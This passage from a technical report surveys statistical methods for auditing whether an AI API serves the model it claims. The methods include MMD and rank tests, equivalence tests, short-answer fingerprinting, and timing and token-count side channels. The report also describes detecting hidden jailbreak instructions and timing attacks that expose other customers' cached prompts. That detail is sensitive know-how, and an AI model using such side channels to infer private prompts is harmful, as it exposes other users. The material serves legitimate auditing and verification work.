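Some successive versions differ more than this. Gao and colleagues estimated distances between models and found that Llama 3 and 3.1 were close, but some generations of OpenAI's GPT models were not. The researchers suggest that different training data or procedures explain the gap. An auditor therefore has to measure the distance between the two versions being compared.

Increasing the number of replies per prompt from ten to 50 raised the power of the character test from 30 to 96 percent against an 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B, and from 38 to 100 percent against a 4-bit copy. Gao and colleagues estimated that an audit of this size would still cost less than $5 at the prices they paid. But when they kept one sample at 250 replies and enlarged only the other, the power of the Hamming test rose only slightly. An auditor can't enlarge the old sample after the model is retired, so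 it is worth saving 50 or more replies per prompt while the old version is still available.

### The 2024 audit of Llama endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints at nine providers, all serving one of four Llama models. Because Meta had published the weights, the researchers could produce the reference samples themselves. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, so an endpoint counted as different in a single test only if it differed from both references at a threshold of 0.01. It failed the audit only if this happened in at least five of ten repeated tests. For the two smaller models, they also used programming problems and chat questions, and adjusted for the extra tests.

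Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed: all four at Amazon, all four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. Some differences were large. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The test could not show why an endpoint differed, and a wrongly implemented sampling setting would also have caused a failure.

The passes are weaker evidence than the failures. Accepting two references made the test less sensitive, and the complete audit procedure never detected an 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B in simulations, so a provider could have served that copy and passed. Percy Liang, one of the authors, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and adds that no provider saw the results before publication.

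The results cover what those endpoints returned during a few weeks in 2024, on models that have since been superseded, so they aren't evidence of what the same companies serve today. But they show that outsiders could find undisclosed differences for less than a dollar per test.

### The rank-based uniformity test

MMD needs several replies to each prompt, and a provider might notice the repetition. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that sends each prompt to the endpoint only once. To compensate, the auditor runs the reference model locally. The procedure has three steps for each prompt.

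1. The auditor collects one reply from the endpoint and 100 from the local reference model.
2. The reference model scores all 101 replies. At each token, it lists every possible next token from most to least probable and notes the position of the one that the reply used. The score is the average logarithm of these positions, so a reply made up of unexpected tokens gets a high score.
3. The auditor finds where the endpoint's score ranks among the 100 reference scores.

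The rank is a number between 0 and 1:

$$r = \frac{b + u\,t}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of reference replies, $b$ is how many of them score lower than the endpoint's reply, $t$ is how many score the same, and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 30 of the 100 reference replies score lower, four score the same and $u$ is 0.5, the rank is 0.32.

If the endpoint runs the reference model under the same settings, its reply is one more draw from the same distribution, and its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from lowest to highest. Over many prompts, the ranks should therefore spread evenly from 0 to 1. If another model is answering, it will tend to choose tokens that are unlikely under the reference model, and too many ranks will be close to 1. If the provider has lowered the temperature, too many will be close to 0.

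To check for evenness, the auditor sorts the ranks from all $n$ prompts and applies the Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up their squared distances from an evenly spaced set:

$$C = \sum_{k=1}^{n}(r_k - e_k)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}, \qquad e_k = \frac{k - 0.5}{n}.$$

Here $r_k$ is the $k$-th lowest rank, and $e_k$ is where it would fall if the ranks were evenly spaced. A large $C$ gives a small p-value.

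Zhu and colleagues compared their test with MMD by mixing an altered model into the endpoint's traffic. They varied the altered model's share from 0 to 100 percent and averaged each test's power over that range. Each test used 100 endpoint replies.

| Change to the model | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B at 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2 3B at 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
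| The same three models at 8 bits | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Hidden jailbreak instructions (six cases) | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

The rank test's gains over MMD were uneven, and neither test reliably detected the 8-bit copies. Part of the rank test's advantage may come from using 100 different prompts, while MMD used ten prompts with ten replies each. Gao and colleagues had found that MMD becomes more powerful with more prompts.

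The rank test was also less sensitive to a trivial formatting difference. One Mistral endpoint left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one place. The MMD test flagged that endpoint every time, while the rank test flagged it 19 percent of the time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test flagged it 21 percent of the time. An auditor using the Hamming kernel should therefore check the raw text before concluding that a model has changed.

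The rank test's main limitation is that it needs a local reference model. *DiFR* (2025), in a comparison of verification methods, notes that the test requires the model's raw token scores, though not the provider's random seed. That restricts it to models with public weights. In principle, the ranks would be uniform under any scoring rule, so an auditor with 100 saved replies per prompt from a closed model could score them with an open model instead. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this, and such scores would probably separate two versions less well.

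### Showing that two models are close enough

Both tests can produce evidence of a difference, but neither can confirm that a company restored the old model, because a test can miss a real difference when the sample is too small. Very large samples cause the opposite problem. Liu and Gandy (2026) point out in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that two real distributions are almost never exactly equal, so with enough data the test will reject any claim of equality. A careless auditor could clear a relabelled model by collecting too few replies, or accuse an honest provider over a server upgrade by collecting very many.

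Equivalence testing avoids both problems by changing the null hypothesis. Statisticians first used it in drug research, to show that a cheaper drug worked about as well as an established one. The auditor chooses a tolerance $\theta$, the largest distance that would still count as a match, and then tests

$$H_0: D(Q,P) \geq \theta \quad \text{against} \quad H_1: D(Q,P) < \theta,$$

where $D$ is a measure of distance such as MMD. The starting assumption is now that the endpoint is not the old model. The auditor can drop that assumption only if the data show that the distance is below the tolerance, so a small sample no longer favors the company.

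In the earlier example of picking a number from one to ten, suppose the auditor decides in advance that the share of "seven" may differ by at most ten percentage points. In spring the model picked "seven" in 85 of 100 replies, and today the endpoint picks it in 83 of 100. An ordinary test finds no significant difference. But the 90 percent confidence interval for the change runs from about −10.5 to +6.5 points, which extends past −10, so the auditor can't declare a match. With 200 replies from each side and the same percentages, the interval shrinks to between −8 and +4 points, and the endpoint passes. This simple form of equivalence test, known as two one-sided tests, checks separately that the share hasn't fallen too far and that it hasn't risen too far.

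Liu and Gandy extend the idea to whole distributions using MMD. In their safer version, the auditor declares a match if

$$\widehat{D} + \gamma < \theta,$$

where $\widehat{D}$ is the observed distance and $\gamma$ is an allowance for sampling error. To find $\gamma$, a computer repeatedly resamples the replies within each sample and measures how far the results stray from the original. The true distance can't exceed the observed distance plus the errors in the two samples, so the rule is cautious. Liu and Gandy also describe a version that uses a normal approximation and needs less data, but it declares too many false matches when the tolerance is small. A rollback audit usually needs a small tolerance, so the first version is the better choice.

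### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance must be larger than the differences that arise when an honest provider serves the same weights, and smaller than the distance between the old and new versions. The lower limit can be surprisingly high. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on two types of Nvidia processor, the rank test raised false alarms 6 to 9 percent of the time and MMD 8 to 14 percent, compared with 5 percent for a perfectly calibrated test.

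Providers add more variation by choosing their own temperatures, default system prompts and penalties for repeating words, which they often don't document. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) at TokenRhythm Technologies studied 26 apparently honest endpoints serving a Qwen or a Gemma model. For each type of test, they built a pool of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, ran the claimed model under each one, and set the alarm threshold high enough to cover them all. When they left repetition penalties out of the pool, their test wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27 percent of the time. With the penalties included, the false-positive rate on honest Qwen endpoints in that setting was at most 3.5 percent.

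This wider tolerance made the older tests much weaker. With 200 requests, Mei and colleagues' adaptations of MMD and the rank test never detected a provider that sent 10 percent of requests to another model. Their own method, API-TAIL, usually detected the substitution when 10 percent of requests went to an unrelated model. It measures how unlikely each reply is under the claimed model, adjusts for the temperature that best fits the whole batch, and counts the replies that still look abnormal.

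The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When Qwen3.6-27B made up 10 percent of traffic claimed to be Qwen3.8-27B, API-TAIL detected it in 33 percent of audits with short replies and 69 percent with long ones. When a different host served the same old release, the rates were 42 percent with short replies and zero with long ones, so an auditor can't assume that a detection rate measured on one host applies to another. These are the company's own results, and they cover substitution of up to 25 percent of traffic, not a complete replacement.

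The auditor can't generate a pool of configurations for a closed model. The best substitute is the set of baselines recorded at different hours and on different days. The auditor computes the distance between each pair of baselines of the old version, then the distance between the old and new versions. Suppose the baselines differ by at most 0.002 and the versions differ by 0.020. A tolerance of 0.005 would allow for ordinary variation and still exclude the new version. If the baselines also differed by 0.020, no tolerance would work and this test could not confirm a rollback. The baselines cover only the servers and settings in use when they were recorded, so an honest provider that has since changed its hardware may still fail the test.

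The auditor should write down the tolerance before testing the endpoint, since anyone who sets it afterwards can pick one that gives the verdict they want. Liu and Gandy suggest a way to calculate a tolerance from the test's power. This tolerance reflects what the sample can establish, but it could still be too wide to exclude the new version.

Even a sensible tolerance leaves room for split traffic. If a router sends a random share $p$ of requests to the old version and the rest to the new one, the formula for MMD gives

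$$\mathrm{MMD}(\text{mixed}, \text{old}) = (1-p)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(\text{new}, \text{old}).$$

If a provider keeps 10 percent of its traffic on the new model, its endpoint is therefore only 1 percent as far from the old version as the new model is. The tolerance of 0.005 is a quarter of the distance between the versions, so the provider could send almost half of its requests to the new model and still be within the limit. To rule out a share above 10 percent, the auditor would need a tolerance of 0.0002, far below the 0.002 difference between the old model's own baselines.

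## Identifying a model from a few short answers

Equality tests need a large sample of the old version's replies, which an auditor who starts after the company has retired that version may not have. The auditor can instead try to identify the model by comparing a few of the endpoint's answers with a library of profiles of known models. The profiles can be small, and someone else may have recorded them. Identification can also suggest which model is answering when the endpoint matches neither the old version nor the new one.

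Asking a model its name is the simplest approach, but Cai and colleagues found it unreliable, and a model can pick up a name from earlier in the conversation. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked several endpoints on OpenRouter. One advertised as Llama 4 Maverick called itself Gemma 4 in two of three replies, and other evidence supported that answer. Another, advertised as Mistral Small 3.2, named Mistral as its developer, which didn't distinguish that model from a later Mistral release. Rollback audits usually face the same problem, since the old and new versions have the same developer and often the same name.

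Instructions can change the name a model gives for itself more easily than they can change how it answers questions. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to tell 15 other models that they were Claude Opus 4.6. All 15 still answered factual questions much as they had before.

### Engineered queries and writing style

LLMmap, which first appeared in 2024, sends eight specially written queries to the model being tested. A trained model turns the replies into a list of numbers and picks the nearest entry in its library. According to Parikh, LLMmap identified 42 model versions with more than 95 percent accuracy. It did worse on newer models. When Fang and colleagues added 16 models to the library and tested each against its own entry, LLMmap misidentified five.

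Writing style can also identify a model. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) cites work by Sun and colleagues, whose classifiers identified which of five models wrote a full chat reply with 97 percent accuracy, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the classifiers need long replies, and a real audit may have to consider dozens of models.

### Habits in short answers

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and different models tend to repeat different answers. When Bruckner asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 47 most often, Llama 3.3 answered 53 most often, and GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

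In July 2026 Bruckner gave ten such tasks to 165 models. The models had to give a random number from 1 to 10, a random number from 1 to 100, a random letter, word, color, animal and city, a favorite number, a favorite color, and the result of a coin flip. Each task was given in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, making 40 combinations of task and language, or cells. Most models answered each cell 30 times at a temperature of 1, and the most expensive ones 15 times. All 326,047 replies cost $34.44 in total.

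Bruckner compares two models by their Jensen–Shannon divergence in each cell, averaged over the cells. For two answer distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M = (P+Q)/2$, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = H(M) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(P) + H(Q)\right], \qquad H(P) = -\sum_a P(a)\log_2 P(a).$$

The entropy $H$ measures, in bits, how unpredictable the answers are. The divergence is 0 when two models answer identically and 1 when they never give the same answer. Suppose one model always answers "heads" and another does so half the time. Their entropies are 0 and 1 bit, which average 0.5. The average distribution is 75 percent heads and 25 percent tails, with an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the divergence is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31.

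Small samples from the same model differ by chance, so their divergence isn't zero. When Bruckner split each model's replies in half, the median distance between the halves was 0.140. The median was 0.227 for the same model at two providers and 0.463 for two different models.

An auditor needs a cutoff to decide from these distances whether an endpoint is serving the claimed model. When the cutoff was set so that Bruckner's method rejected honest endpoints and accepted impostors at the same rate, that rate was 7.3 percent with all 40 cells and 10.6 percent with eight cells, or about 120 one-word replies. Even with all 40 cells, the method would reject about one honest endpoint in 14, so a rejection alone isn't enough to justify an accusation. Most of the impostors came from a different family than the claimed model, so the error rate is probably higher for successive versions of the same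 model.

Changing the host adds more errors. When the reference came from a different provider, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. The distance between GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure service and GPT-4 on OpenAI's own service was 0.392, not far below the typical distance between different models.

Parikh needs fewer replies because the method doesn't estimate a distance between distributions. It computes how likely each known model was to give exactly the answers received. The library holds 94 models' answers to 96 requests such as "Name a smell", with up to eight one-word answers per request. For each answer received, the method estimates the probability that a given model would produce it:

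$$q = \frac{k + 0.1}{s + 0.1\,v}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of times the model gave that answer to that question in the library, $s$ is the number of answers saved for that model and question, and $v$ is one more than the number of distinct answers across all models. The method adds the logarithms of these probabilities and assigns the endpoint to the model with the highest total.

Suppose an endpoint is asked to name a smell and answers "petrichor", the scent of rain on dry ground. One model gave that answer in six of eight saved replies, and another never did. If $v$ is 20, the formula gives the answer a probability of 6.1/10 under the first model and 0.1/10 under the second, a ratio of 61 to 1. The 0.1 in the formula prevents a single answer from completely ruling out a model just because it is missing from that model's saved replies.

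The method identified the exact model 92.5 percent of the time from forty answers to different questions, and 98.4 percent of the time from all 96. In a comparison on 66 of the questions, using forty answers, the likelihood score was 92 percent accurate and Jensen–Shannon distance was 65 percent accurate. The method also identified all ten models in a blind test on a second host, DeepInfra, although ten successes are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 69 percent.

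A single reply can contain many choices. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked each of 51 models to write 294 integers between 1 and 355. Their classifier combines statistics, such as how often each number appears, with a small neural network that tracks how each number depends on the ones before it. It identified the model with 92.72 percent accuracy from one reply and 97.12 percent from four. Accuracy was 50 percent when it used only the first 32 numbers.

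Profiles this small are cheap enough to collect for every major model. Bruckner and Parikh have each published the model replies they collected, with dates, so an auditor may find a record of the old version made while it was still in service. But models can disappear before anyone finishes recording them. Three left OpenRouter before Parikh had collected eight answers to any question.

Another limitation of Parikh's and Meng's methods is that they always pick a model from the library. If a company served an unreleased model, Parikh's method would assign it to its nearest relative in the library, quite possibly the old version. A narrow margin between the top two candidates would be a warning sign. Parikh asked each endpoint every question four times. At the typical endpoint that matched its stated name, the four answers to a question were together about five times as likely, on average,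 under the claimed model as under the runner-up. Parikh hasn't tested whether narrow margins reliably expose unknown models.

### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

KBF uses factual recall instead of random choices. It relies on questions that one model answers consistently while others often disagree. These questions fall between easy facts that most models know, such as the boiling point of water, and very obscure facts, for which a model may give a different answer each time. A wrong answer is as useful as a right one, provided the model repeats it.

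Fang and colleagues build a test in three steps:

1. The auditor asks the reference model to propose obscure numerical facts, such as boiling points, chromosome counts and release years of software. Questions stay in the test only if the model gives the same answer under varied settings.
2. The auditor asks the retained questions again and counts how often the reference model departs from its recorded answers. This gives an upper limit on its error rate, with 99 percent confidence.
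3. The endpoint gets the same questions. A binomial test checks whether it disagrees with the recorded answers more often than the limit allows.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its own answers on three of 224 questions, or about 1.3 percent, which puts the upper limit for that rate at about 4.4 percent. If an endpoint answers all 224 questions, the test flags it when 16 or more answers, or about 7 percent, don't match.

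Fang and colleagues tested KBF on 155 pairings of 16 models, in which the substitute was cheaper than the advertised model or in the same price tier. KBF detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms when each model was compared with itself. They also tested 28 endpoints at six resellers and found seven that were inconsistent with the advertised model, including six advertised as Claude models. On one reseller's Claude Sonnet 4.6 endpoint, 43.8 percent of the answers differed from the recorded ones. The test can't establish why an endpoint differs, though a mismatch that large is hard to attribute to ordinary server noise.

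A company faking a rollback would serve a stronger model under a weaker one's name, and KBF is less reliable in that direction. It detected 72 of 85 such substitutions. A stronger model can often correctly answer questions at the edge of the weaker model's knowledge, so it gives many of the same answers. For example, the test built from Qwen3.5-27B measured only 15 percent disagreement with the much larger Qwen3.5-397B and didn't flag it, while the test built from the larger model measured 46 percent disagreement with the smaller one and flagged it. All 13 misses involved tests with 115 questions or fewer.

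An auditor should therefore build a test for each version while both are available. If the endpoint also matches the new version's test, the company has probably relabelled the new model, because a much weaker version would probably answer many of those questions differently.

Questions recorded months earlier can become outdated. After 179 days, ten of the 11 endpoints that Fang and colleagues retested still matched their original answers, but GLM-5's disagreement had risen from 4.2 to 16.5 percent. In a separate experiment, the test also accepted all nine quantized endpoints. This tolerance helps with identification but means KBF may miss throttling by quantization.

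### Choices between equivalent tools

Many models can call outside tools, such as email or calendar programs. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a model several tools that would all do the same job and records which one it picks. It repeats each of 20 tasks 50 times, shuffling the order of the tools. To compare two models, it calculates the share of picks each tool gets from each model, uses the sum of the squared differences between these shares as the test statistic, and computes the p-value with a permutation test.

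AgentProv distinguished the models in all 630 pairs drawn from 36 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and in all 36 pairs drawn from nine OpenAI models. It raised no false alarms when comparing any of these models with itself. But it needs 1,000 replies from each model or version it compares, so it can't be used unless someone saved that many from the old version.

AgentProv's main advantage is that it is less sensitive to hidden system prompts. Wang and colleagues gave five models three different system prompts each without changing the weights. AgentProv wrongly reported a different model in one of the 15 cases, compared with ten for Model Equality Testing and eight for the rank-based test. A system prompt of a single space made Model Equality Testing report a different model for three of the five.

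### Telling successive versions apart

A rollback audit has to distinguish models from the same family, which these methods are most likely to confuse. When Parikh used all 96 questions, every remaining error was within a family. The same was true when Meng and colleagues used integer sequences with four or more replies, and they report how often the classifier made these errors.

| Model that answered | Model named instead | With one reply | With five replies |
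|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4% | 1% |
| GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | 58% | 50% |
| GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | 14% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 42% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | 55% | 33% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 38% | 14% |

If Google openly replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash with 3.7 Flash, the classifier would usually still identify the model as 3.8 Flash, and an auditor who trusted it would falsely accuse Google of relabelling. Collecting more replies would make this mistake more likely. The classifier may favour 3.8 Flash because it was trained on 132 replies from that model and only 63 from 3.7 Flash. The percentages are rough because the test set contained only 14 replies from 3.7 Flash, and the groups of five reused them in different combinations.

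Parikh's results are more encouraging. Overall accuracy with all 96 questions was 98.4 percent, even though the library included seven Claude Opus releases, from 4.1 to 5.5, and several generations of GPT, Gemini and Qwen. But the test answers came from the same collection runs as the profiles. On a live service, Mistral's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 looked most like a later release, Mistral Small 2603, in two runs and like the older Mixtral 8x22B in a third. Parikh could not determine whether Mistral was serving a newer model under the old name or the claimed model with extra text in its prompt.

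KBF detected all 12 substitutions within a family, but most were between models of different sizes. The closest to a version change was GLM-5 against GLM-4.7. AgentProv's 36 OpenAI pairs are also good evidence that related models can be told apart, although they include easier pairs such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Bruckner measured only how often the nearest model belonged to the right family, and it did 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.4 percent by chance.

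The published results therefore don't give an error rate for the usual rollback question of whether an endpoint serves one large closed model or its immediate successor. An auditor with profiles of both models can estimate that rate in advance. Choosing between two candidates should be easier than choosing among 94, and the auditor can favor questions that the two versions answer differently. In Parikh's tests, accuracy was 81.1 percent with ten selected questions asked twice, compared with 67.5 percent for ten random ones. The auditor has to select questions using one half of the saved replies and measure accuracy on the other half, because using the same replies for both would overstate accuracy.

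### Ancestry and later training

Model provenance testing means checking whether one model was built from another. Fingerprints can provide evidence of this because a new model often keeps tendencies from the weights it started with. In Bruckner's study, Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek model, was closer to three DeepSeek models than to any others.

A less certain case is Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model. Bruckner found that it was 0.141 away from Qwen3 235B, a model with public weights. This is almost exactly the median distance between two halves of the same model's replies. Parikh used different questions and found that the two models were each other's nearest neighbors. A coincidence is therefore unlikely, but neither result proves that Writer used Qwen's weights.

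Innocent explanations are possible. Writer may have built Palmyra X5 on openly available weights, as with its successor, Palmyra x6, which Writer says is based on GLM-5.2. The two models may also have learned from similar data. OpenRouter bills Palmyra X5 customers for 243 input tokens on a one-line question, compared with 12 for GPT-4o, so added text may be influencing the answers. Bruckner treats the anomalies in the study as statistical findings rather than accusations, and mentions updated weights, approved quantization and caching as harmless causes of unexpected results.

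In a rollback audit, a fine-tuned descendant of the old model could pass for the old model because it inherits that model's habits. But resemblance isn't a reliable guide to ancestry, because some kinds of training erase it. Nvidia built one Nemotron model from Llama 3.3, but the model's answers were closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's. Wang and colleagues found that three Hermes models stayed close to the different models they were built from, while reasoning training moved a Qwen3 model about 14 times as far from its relatives as they were from one another.

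Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can make models with different origins look alike. In AgentProv's tests, the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 resembled each other even though they had different base models. Wang and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to copy a larger one's tool choices. The copy passed the test on the tasks used in training but failed on new ones, which is another reason to keep some questions private.

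### System prompts and reasoning settings

Changes outside the weights can also alter a fingerprint. Parikh asked 14 models 31 questions twice each and identified them 98 percent of the time without a system prompt. Adding "You are a helpful assistant." reduced this to 89 percent, and giving the models a made-up name and personality reduced it to 86 percent. KBF tolerated most of the system prompts that Fang and colleagues tried, but an instruction to give approximate answers caused a false alarm for Kimi K2.

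Reasoning is a bigger problem for a rollback audit. Some models write hidden reasoning before they answer, so their first visible word is no longer a quick choice. Bruckner excluded models whose reasoning could not be turned off, along with several that used 40 to 60 tokens to produce one visible word. Parikh included reasoning models at their default settings and found an endpoint advertised as Kimi K2.5 whose answers looked like those of its predecessor, Kimi K2. That endpoint was not using reasoning. When Parikh turned off reasoning at other Kimi K2.5 endpoints, all three that returned usable answers also looked like Kimi K2.

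A company could therefore turn off reasoning in its current model and appear to have restored the previous one while still running the newer weights. To guard against this, an auditor has to record the current model's answers with reasoning on and off before the announced rollback, and check whether they can still distinguish the current model without reasoning from the old one.

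## Reading response times, token counts and exposed probabilities

When a provider turns off a model's reasoning, its answers change, the first word arrives sooner, and the bill shows fewer tokens. An auditor who saved response times and token counts along with the text already has this evidence, and some endpoints also return log probabilities. All of these depend on the model, but a provider can alter several of them without changing the model.

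### Where the delay comes from

The time to first token covers the trip across the network, any wait in the provider's queue, and prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once. Prefill takes longer for longer prompts and larger models. If the model reasons before answering and the service hides the reasoning, the time to first token includes the time spent reasoning too.

For every token after that, the server has to load and apply the whole network, as *APEX* (2026), a paper on faster decoding, explains. On a lightly loaded server, moving the weights out of memory usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so the interval between tokens is at least

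$$t = \frac{N\,b}{B},$$

where $N$ is the number of active weights, $b$ is the number of bytes per weight and $B$ is the memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the hardware can read per second. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their weights for each token, and only that part counts towards $N$.

The figures below are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Model served | Memory bandwidth | Weights read per token | Shortest interval |
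|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights at 16 bits | 4 TB/s | 140 GB | 35 ms |
| 35 billion weights at 16 bits | 4 TB/s | 70 GB | 17.5 ms |
| 70 billion weights at 8 bits | 4 TB/s | 70 GB | 17.5 ms |
| 70 billion weights at 16 bits | 8 TB/s | 140 GB | 17.5 ms |

If the interval falls from 35 to 17.5 milliseconds, the provider may have switched to a smaller model, quantized the old one or bought faster hardware, and the auditor can't determine which from speed alone.

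A provider can slow responses without changing the model's weights by batching more customers together on a server. The server reads the weights once per step for the whole batch, so a larger batch shares each read among more customers. Neelam, Heinlein and colleagues (2025) note in *SPIRe* that a low cost per token requires large batches, but each customer then waits longer for each step.

Speculative decoding can speed the service up just as easily. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the gain at two to three times and notes that the distribution of outputs stays identical. An equality test would correctly find no change, while a timing test would raise an alarm. If the main model accepts each proposed token with probability $\alpha$ and the draft contains $k$ tokens, the average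 number of tokens per step is

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{k+1}}{1-\alpha}.$$

With five proposed tokens, this gives 3.7 tokens per step when $\alpha$ is 0.8 and 2.0 when it is 0.5. Predictable text therefore arrives faster than surprising text, a side effect that *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) treats as a security weakness. The size of the gain is hard to predict from outside. In tests on AMD processors, vLLM (2026) found that the gain varied with the drafting method, the model family and the workload. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) adds that the overhead of drafting depends on hardware and software as well as on the models. To compare speeds fairly, an auditor should ask for the same text every time, for example by telling the model to copy a fixed passage.

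Repeating a prompt can also distort response times, because many services cache prompts. When a new prompt starts with the same words as a recent one, the server reuses its earlier work and the first token arrives sooner. Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 for *Timing Attacks on Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. They compared response times for repeated 5,000-token prompts and fresh random ones, and detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them, one customer's prompt could speed up another's. An auditor can avoid the cache by starting each timed prompt with new random text of the same length.

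### What timing studies have shown

*LLMs Have Rhythm* (Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to identify models by their timing. Its first tests used 16 open models with one to nine billion weights, all running on one consumer graphics card. The average interval between tokens ranged from 2.9 to 9.9 milliseconds across models, and each model's intervals varied little. Larger models in the same family were slower, but by less than the simple formula predicts. Llama 3 8B has about eight times as many weights as Llama 3.2 1B but took only 2.4 times as long. The formula also fails for a Granite mixture of experts with three billion weights, which was nearly as slow as a conventional Granite model with eight billion. On an ordinary processor in the same machine, all the models ran about ten times slower.

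A local network added less than a millisecond. Alhazbi and colleagues then put the client in Sweden and the server in Qatar. The client could now time only packets, which may hold several tokens each. Average gaps rose to between 57 and 176 milliseconds, with standard deviations of 101 to 306, and the models' distributions overlapped heavily.

Averaging over many packets can still reveal a large difference in model size. By the standard approximation, about 210 gaps between packets from each model would give an 80 percent chance of telling Llama 3 8B from Llama 3.2 3B at the averages measured in that experiment. Comparing Llama 2 7B with Llama 3 8B is more like detecting a rollback, because the two are a generation apart. Their averages over the internet were 125.5 and 124.2 milliseconds, and telling them apart would take more than 300,000 gaps from each, assuming a perfectly steady network.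 If the network drifted by two milliseconds from one day to the next, it would hide the difference however many gaps the auditor collected.

Alhazbi and colleagues concluded that simple timing comparisons are probably impractical over the internet, so they trained a neural network designed for sequences to identify the model from 36 features of half-second windows of traffic. These include the packet rate, the regularity of the gaps between packets and the relation between packet size and timing. For most of the remote open models, the network scored above 0.85 on F1, which combines how often it is right when it identifies a model with how often it correctly identifies that model's traffic. It scored only 0.6 to 0.7 for the Phi models, partly because it confused Phi-3 with Phi-3.5, which has the same number of weights.

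The researchers also tested ten proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, training on about 3,000 seconds of traffic from each.

| Test traffic | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Collected on a different day | 85% |
| Collected in Sweden after training in Qatar | 74% |
| Sent through a virtual private network (VPN) | 71% |

These results show that timing and packet size carried information about a model across a real network, but they are weak evidence about commercial endpoints in 2026. Alhazbi and colleagues captured traffic from the companies' chat websites rather than from the endpoints that developers use, and providers have since replaced the models. The classifier always had to choose among ten known models, and it was most likely to confuse models from the same company, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The researchers suggest retraining it when a provider changes its hardware, but an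 auditor can't do that for a model the provider has withdrawn. The auditor also can't rely on packet sizes, because some providers add padding to hide them. According to *NetEcho* (2025), Cloudflare pads all its traffic, while OpenAI and others pad traffic from their chat websites.

Newer work reports higher accuracy under easier conditions. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sent 60 prompts 100 times each to ten open models, and a classifier identified the right model 97.7 percent of the time on average. They ran all ten on their own server and recorded the packets at the client, so the test included little of the noise that a distant commercial service adds.

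Two of those models were Qwen3-14B-Base and MegaScience-Qwen3-14B, which is, judging by its name, a further-trained version of the first. Two models with the same architecture should take the same time per token. But the classifier averaged above 90 percent, the most it could have reached without telling these two apart, so it must have relied partly on something other than speed, most likely reply length. An auditor could use reply length to tell successive versions apart, but a new system prompt can also change how long replies are.

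Timing can also reveal a model's general design. In *Leaky Language Models*, Majidi, Mireshghallah and Taram (2026) inferred from timing alone that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used speculative decoding. For Llama models, they searched for the number of layers and other dimensions that best explained the measured intervals, and a nearly correct design was among the top ten guesses more than 90 percent of the time. This could expose a provider that had substituted a much smaller model, but it can't expose relabelling when the old and new versions have the same dimensions, as successive snapshots often do.

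### What the token count gives away

Different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, split the same passage differently. If the old and new versions use different tokenizers, a single request can distinguish them, because the token count for a fixed text doesn't vary at random.

The auditor first has to subtract the tokens that the provider adds. Gu and colleagues note that many services add a small, constant number for formatting and default instructions, and that random letters separated by spaces come to exactly one token per letter with all the commonly used tokenizers. If the auditor sends 100 such letters and the service bills 112 tokens, the provider has added 12. A test passage billed at 472 tokens therefore contains 460. If the saved counts for that passage are 500 under the old version and 460 under the new one, the endpoint is using the new version's tokenizer.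 Spaced letters would not work as the test passage because every version would give the same count. Program code, long numbers and rarer languages are more likely to expose a difference.

A token count that matches the new version is strong evidence against a rollback, although a gateway that computes its own counts could also produce this match. A match with the old version is less informative. It rules out simple relabelling if the provider reports honestly, but not a quantized or fine-tuned copy of the old model, which normally has the same tokenizer. When both versions share a tokenizer, the check can't distinguish them.

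The auditor can partly verify the reported count by setting a limit of, say, 50 output tokens and asking the model to copy out the passage. The reply should stop at the fiftieth token, which usually falls at a different place in the text if the tokenizer is different.

### Counting hidden reasoning

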